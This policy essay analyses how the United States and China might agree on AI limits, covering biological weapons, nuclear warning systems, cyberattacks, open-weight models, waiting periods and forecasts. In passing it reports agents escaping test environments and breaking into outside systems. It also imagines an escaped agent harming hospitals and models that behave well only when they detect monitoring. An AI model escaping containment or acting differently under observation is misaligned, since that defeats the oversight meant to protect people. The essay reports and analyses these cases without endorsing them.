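The Biological Weapons Convention already binds both governments, so a promise not to use AI to make biological weapons would add little. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it covered private groups. Each government could require its AI developers to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, and to block that help before release. Each could also require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, which would work even if the customer had used a foreign model.

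Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by creating "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was to use AI to catch countries that break the treaty, and it did not address how to stop AI from helping them. Trump did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it.

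The proposal is still significant, because Trump made it one day before his adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global AI governance at the Security Council. It suggests the administration can accept international work on AI when it serves an existing treaty and leaves American companies alone. It also comes close to China's long-standing demand for binding checks under the convention. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. But China would be unlikely to trust an AI system built and run by the United States, so the two countries would have to develop it together or have others do so.

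If the US and China agreed to bar AI models from helping users make pathogens, developers would lose little business, since few customers need that help. Some biologists do need answers about dangerous viruses, and developers could give approved researchers wider access. The agreement would be least effective against a secret government laboratory, which could use its own model without safeguards.

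### What could written military rules add?

The 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons doesn't cover the information those humans receive. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false. An officer today might receive the same warning, with a stated confidence of 99%, from an AI system that had already combined all the sensor data.

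The two governments could agree in writing not to treat an AI assessment alone as confirmation of an attack, and to require that officers see the original data from at least two kinds of sensor. Neither side could check whether the other was complying, but each would have a strong reason to comply, because a leader who launches over a false alarm invites the destruction of his own country.

The wider promise about "major military actions" that Bessent described would need a list of the actions it covers. The list could include strikes on the other country's territory, attacks on satellites and attacks on crewed ships, and exclude guns that shoot down incoming missiles. China supported a rule of this type in 2018, when it told a UN meeting that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. However, China defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban might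 not have covered any real weapon, and the United States has opposed a binding treaty on the subject.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". As an easier first step, officers from the two countries could work through invented crises together, such as a drone misidentifying a coastguard ship, without revealing how their real systems work.

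### Could they spare power grids and hospitals?

Both governments have already accepted a general, non-binding rule that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure with cyberattacks in peacetime. A UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed on it in 2015. Since 2023 American officials have accused Chinese hackers of hiding in American power, water and transport networks to prepare for a possible war. China denies this and accuses American intelligence of hacking too, including an attack on the centre that keeps China's national time.

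The two countries also have one discouraging precedent. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal business secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

The United States and China would find it hard to believe each other's promises to stay out of their power grids, because each would suspect the other of keeping hidden access for wartime, and unused access is difficult to detect.

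A narrower rule might work better, under which the two governments agree never to release AI agents that choose their own targets or spread by themselves in civilian infrastructure. An attacker has a selfish reason to avoid such agents, because it might lose control of them. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, including at a Russian oil company. An AI agent that could find new flaws as it spread would be much harder to stop. The rule would not restrict ordinary spying, so it is less ambitious but more realistic.

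### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

When the two governments agreed to hold talks in May, the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Neither country gains when a gang steals a model that can break into banks. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the two countries have already agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, another crime that easily crosses borders.

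Criminals can get a powerful model by stealing it or by downloading it legally. Shared security standards would help against theft. IFP warns that AI companies can't yet prevent well-resourced, state-backed hackers from stealing their models. Large developers can afford a highly secure data centre for running models. IFP cites a RAND estimate that a small one would cost $37 million to $50 million to build as a proof of concept, and a full-scale one $277 million to $345 million.

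American companies most fear theft by people working for the Chinese government, so Washington would not want to describe its defences to Beijing in detail. Bucknall and colleagues advise sharing only general standards. The two sides could agree on what level of protection a dangerous model needs and let each company decide how to reach it.

Models that anyone can legally download are a bigger problem. The best open-weight model for hacking is Chinese and only about half a year behind the leading American models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall it. An agreement could forbid the open release of any model that gives serious help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Developers could still build such models and sell supervised access to them.

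China would give up more than the United States under this rule, because free models have won its companies customers and influence abroad. It might still accept the rule if the threshold were high enough to affect only a few models and if American open-weight developers had to follow it too. Beijing also has its own reason to accept, since Chen Yixin fears AI-assisted hacking and a gang can use a Chinese model against Chinese targets.

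### Proposals close to a development limit

Scientists from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track II meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, have produced several joint statements since 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes one from 2024 warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The scientists who met in Beijing that year proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, they supported joint research on verification.

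Some of their requests would affect the pace of development. The first statement, in 2023, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A company that now spends 10% would have to cut its other research by about a quarter, unless it raised more money. The Beijing red lines also rule out AI that improves itself without human approval, which could restrict the automated research that both countries' companies are pursuing.

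These statements show that experts from both countries can agree on specific wording, but they are weaker evidence that the governments would agree. People who attend such meetings already worry about extreme risks, and none of them can make commitments on behalf of a ministry. Negotiators could still use the experts' red lines on weapons and cyberattacks as a first draft.

IFP's August 2026 proposal for joint guidelines and preparation for verification is more cautious. The two governments would discuss which verification tools to use and whether each side or a third party would do the checking. IFP thinks China has its own reason to take part. The computing power needed to train a given model may be falling at least tenfold each year, so Chinese companies could soon face the same dangers as American ones.

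However, guidelines on automated research would have to specify when the research becomes too dangerous to continue without stronger safeguards. If the two governments agreed on that point, they would have defined when a limit on development should take effect, without promising to follow one. Trump's officials might therefore refuse to discuss the guidelines. China has a different reason to hesitate, because the same IFP report recommends much tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy.

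## What could lead the two governments to accept limits on development?

Neither government has proposed a limit on AI development, so the existing proposals come from investors, researchers and company executives. The mildest would slow the building of data centres, and the strictest would stop almost all frontier training. Each would require at least one government, and probably both, to change position.

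### What would the proposed limits require?

In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger suggests that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres they may build. He argues that recursive self-improvement needs so much additional computing capacity that even a crude cap would delay it considerably. Each government would declare its largest sites, and inspectors would visit them much as they visit nuclear plants. Wenger thinks the United States could use the time to fix its electricity supply, while China could build up demand at home and rely less on exports. He expects share prices to fall, but prefers a fall now to a worse one later.

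This cap would leave existing data centres running. A one-gigawatt site could hold roughly a million H100s, which could complete about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, some 150 times the estimated total used to train GPT-4. Equal allowances would also favour the United States. Huawei's chips do about 40% as much computing as Nvidia's with the same power, so China would need 2.5 gigawatts to match each American gigawatt.

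The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is far stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's models.

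The institute wants a halt because it believes developers won't learn to align superintelligence before they build it. The paper adds that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse, so a government could support it without sharing that belief. Both countries would still have to give up a great deal. American companies would lose the growth their investors are paying for, and China would have to stop while it was behind.

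A conditional treaty would require the two governments to give up much less at first. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes one that would restrict development only when models came close to being able to cause global harm. Both governments could sign it and continue development as before. But they would then have to agree on when a model was too close, and a government about to gain an advantage would have a strong incentive to argue that the limit had not been reached.

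### The waiting period in Amodei's November essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and that a regulator be able to extend the wait considerably. Safety work would be exempt, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

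A required wait would slow development most when AI was improving itself fastest. If a developer needs 120 days to get from one generation of models to the next, a 14-day wait would add at most 12% to that time, and a 90-day wait at most 75%. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. But if automation cut the interval to 30 days, a 90-day wait could make it up to four times as long. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it.

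In September, Amodei considered both capability thresholds and a limit on the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers the thresholds. Hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work at one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this differently. Two rival governments would find it even harder to agree on a measure. Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce the limits.

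Amodei's waiting period would bind American companies, and he does not propose a matching one for China. He still wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to InfoCom, he would also cut off China's remote access to data centres. He and OpenAI support three bills, described in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Lawmakers are trying to attach the three bills to a defence bill that must pass this year.

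Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". thezvi points out that this is an argument against America stopping alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei's essay leaves that open, so Beijing still has no offer of equal restraint.

If Congress passed a waiting period, Washington could ask China to adopt a rule that American companies already followed. Chinese developers would have to report when each new model finished training, and American officials would struggle to check those dates without access to the laboratories.

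### Would a serious incident change either refusal?

In February 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that the evidence of danger was enough to worry him but not enough to make two competing superpowers stop. Only a truly convincing threat to civilisation would do that, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. Some researchers call the point at which leaders accept that such a threat is real a "risk awareness moment". *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and charts* examines whether both countries could reach it early enough for an agreement to help.

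The US government has already reacted to one AI scare, which came from a demonstration of what a model could do rather than from a disaster. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos model, which was very good at finding software flaws, as a "gamechanger". After the model's limited release in the spring, the administration considered requiring a government review of new models and agreed to talks with China.

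But the review became much weaker before Trump approved it. Ferguson reports that Trump postponed an order on 21 May because he feared it would hinder the American lead. The version he signed on 2 June asks some companies to voluntarily submit powerful models 30 days before release. Ten days later, his government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Governments can also want to use a capability that frightens them, as well as control it. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive hacking.

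The Cuban missile crisis had a similarly mixed effect. It led to the hotline, but it also convinced Soviet leaders that they had been too weak, and they spent years building more missiles. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, a technical breakthrough, led the United States to spend more on rockets and science. If an American or Chinese laboratory announced that AI could now do all its research, the other country might race harder or try to sabotage the work.

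Whether an AI accident led to limits would therefore depend heavily on its details. If an escaped agent damaged hospitals in both countries and it was clear from its logs that nobody had ordered it to, both leaders would have reason to limit similar systems. If it came from American servers and damaged only China, Chinese leaders might take this for an attack and want stronger AI of their own. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* warns that such events could escalate quickly when critical infrastructure is involved and neither side can tell what the other intended.

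### Would proof that developers can't control their models be enough?

Evidence that developers can lose control of AI models is accumulating, though there has been no great disaster. The Indian Express reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all escaped test environments and broken into outside systems. It attributes the escapes to badly designed tests. If that is right, developers should build better tests and need not slow down. If models keep escaping from improved environments, this explanation will be much less convincing.

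American evidence alone is unlikely to persuade Beijing, especially when it comes from companies that support chip controls. Chinese researchers would have to find the same behaviour in Chinese models, and more of them are now looking for it. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any model over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

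The most persuasive evidence would come from a test that both countries could run on their own models. If American and Chinese testers each found that their best models behaved well only when they detected monitoring, and that the usual fixes didn't work, neither government could dismiss the danger as the other's propaganda. Either government could still bet that its own engineers would solve the problem first.

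### Would a change in the American lead help?

If China caught up with the United States, as the Soviet Union had before SALT I, it would lose its main reason to fear that a limit would keep it in second place. But American officials might become less willing to accept one. Amodei argued in 2025 that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing forward. A larger American lead might make American officials more willing and China less so, though Trump's confidence in the current lead has not made him want to slow down.

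A change in what Washington thinks it would lose by slowing down may matter more than the size of its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers progress more easily because they follow American ones. They distill American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data months later at much lower prices. Like IFP, the article estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it couldn't follow American work.

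On this account, China would slow down too if the United States did. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

These estimates rely on little evidence, mainly a few distillation experiments. American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early results show that its defences have cut the amount of data copiers obtain by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. The better the defences work, the less an American slowdown would hold China back.

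ChinaTalk's argument weakens Trump's main objection to slowing down, but it also suggests that the United States could start without China. The United States could test the argument with a one-year rule requiring a waiting period, measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI before and after. If the gap barely changed, American officials would know that some restraint did little to reduce their country's lead, and they could offer to continue the rule if China accepted a similar one.

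### Elections and public opinion

Americans in both parties are worried about AI. Ferguson (June 2026) cites a poll in which two-thirds of respondents were concerned about AI's rapid development and 76% wanted regulation. Among Trump's voters, 60% were worried and almost 80% wanted more regulation. He also cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which two-thirds of people aged 18 to 29 preferred a slower pace, and older people were even more likely to think AI was moving too fast. September's Reuters/Ipsos poll had similar results.

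As reported, none of these polls included a question about a joint limit with China. Some people who want AI to slow down might change their minds if told that China could cheat. Opposition to data centres is a stronger sign of commitment, because voters have acted on it. Local resistance blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025.

The Business Times reports that the Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), but it would need Trump's signature. A formal treaty with China would need two-thirds of the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats voted for it, 11 Republicans would have to join them. Trump could instead make a less formal agreement, but his successor could more easily abandon it.

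Congress is also trying to tighten chip controls. The elections have therefore made limits on American companies more likely, but have not made a bargain with Beijing much more likely. Wenger hopes that Trump will copy Richard Nixon, whose record as an anti-communist protected him from charges of weakness when he visited China in 1972. Trump has similar freedom within his party, but he would have to explain why he was limiting a technology whose dangers he had called a hoax.

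Chinese opinion is harder to judge, and there appears to be no good public poll on whether Chinese people want AI to slow down. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people can like AI products while wanting them to improve more slowly. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so public anger would probably influence them only if it threatened social stability, for example after large job losses.

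The terms of an agreement may matter more to Beijing than public opinion. The Korea Times reports that the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. Equal limits on both countries or looser US chip controls might remove that suspicion, but more alarming evidence of AI's dangers would not.

### Pressure from companies and their staff

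The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now want limits on their own industry, which makes it harder for Trump to argue that he is protecting it from regulation. Anthropic has also partly delayed its next model, though smaller research projects continue. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving models to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following.

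Employees could slow a laboratory without any law if many of its best researchers threatened to leave, because companies can't easily replace them. July's petition contained no such threat. Chinese engineers have much less freedom to organise a public campaign.

So far, the executives have had limited success in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually seek favourable regulation slowly and in private, while this debate is public.

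The industry also spends heavily to oppose AI rules. Leading the Future, a political action committee that argues such rules would help China gain superiority, had raised more than $125 million in the year to June 2026. One of its backers is Greg Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November call for limits. A person can oppose badly written rules and still want a ceiling on superintelligence, but lawmakers have reason to ask which of these causes the industry will fund.

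### Do small agreements lead to limits?

In March 1985, governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer. It committed them to do research and share information, but not to cut the chemicals that damaged the layer. Two months later, British scientists reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main chemicals. The earlier convention had given them a place to negotiate and an agreed body of science, so they could act quickly when the damage proved worse.

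China joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals only in 1991, after richer countries had created a fund to help developing ones pay for the change. This is a useful precedent because China accepted a limit on an industry it wanted to expand, once the terms had improved. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals and nobody expected to gain global dominance by producing more of the old ones.

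Climate negotiations also started with a general convention, in 1992, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that required the US to cut emissions without new commitments from developing countries such as China. Critics fear that AI negotiations would also continue for decades while the problem grew.

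The US–China talks on AI could make limits on development more likely or less likely. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the expert exchange they recommend as "not a negotiation at all", though it might lead to understandings short of formal commitments. The Korea Times article also argues against a package deal and treats it as enough for each side to see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Both aims are worthwhile, but the governments could achieve them without ever discussing a limit. Officials could even cite the incident channel as proof that they had dealt with the danger.

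The preparations the two governments make will show whether they are serious about accepting limits. An incident channel with trained staff would produce a shared record of accidents, which negotiators could use to decide what to limit. Joint work on testing could produce a common measure of capability, and the verification work that IFP recommends could provide ways to check that a limit is being followed. If the two governments had all this ready when a disaster happened, they could agree on a limit in months instead of years, but annual meetings that produced only statements would not save them any time.

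### What do forecasters expect?

On the closest question, Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, gave a 9% chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier development before 2029, about when Trump's term ends. An older Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers treaties that only monitor development as well as those that control it. So does *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, also on Metaculus, which is about whether one will be signed. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is about a halt with serious enforcement, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

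| Question | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" (Metaculus) | June 2026 | 9%, from 49 forecasters |
| Will both be "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development"? (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 19% for 2030, 30% for 2035, 40% for 2040 |
| Will both have signed such a treaty? (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 35% before 2030, 58% before 2035, 70% before 2040 |
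| "Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033?" (Manifold) | March 2026 | 23%, from very few traders |

None of the four forecasts is a good guide to the position in December 2026, because all of them came before the Hugging Face incident, the Washington summit and the midterm elections. An agreement that restricted nothing could satisfy either treaty question. A country can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it, which may explain part of the difference between the two questions' probabilities, but those forecasts were also made seven months apart.

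No expert survey appears to give a probability for a US–China limit. Journalists' judgements are less precise than the forecasts but more recent. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely in September but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The 9% forecast is the most relevant of the four, but later events could have raised or lowered it. Company leaders and voters have since put more pressure on Washington to slow AI, while Trump has rejected both a slowdown and joint governance with Xi.
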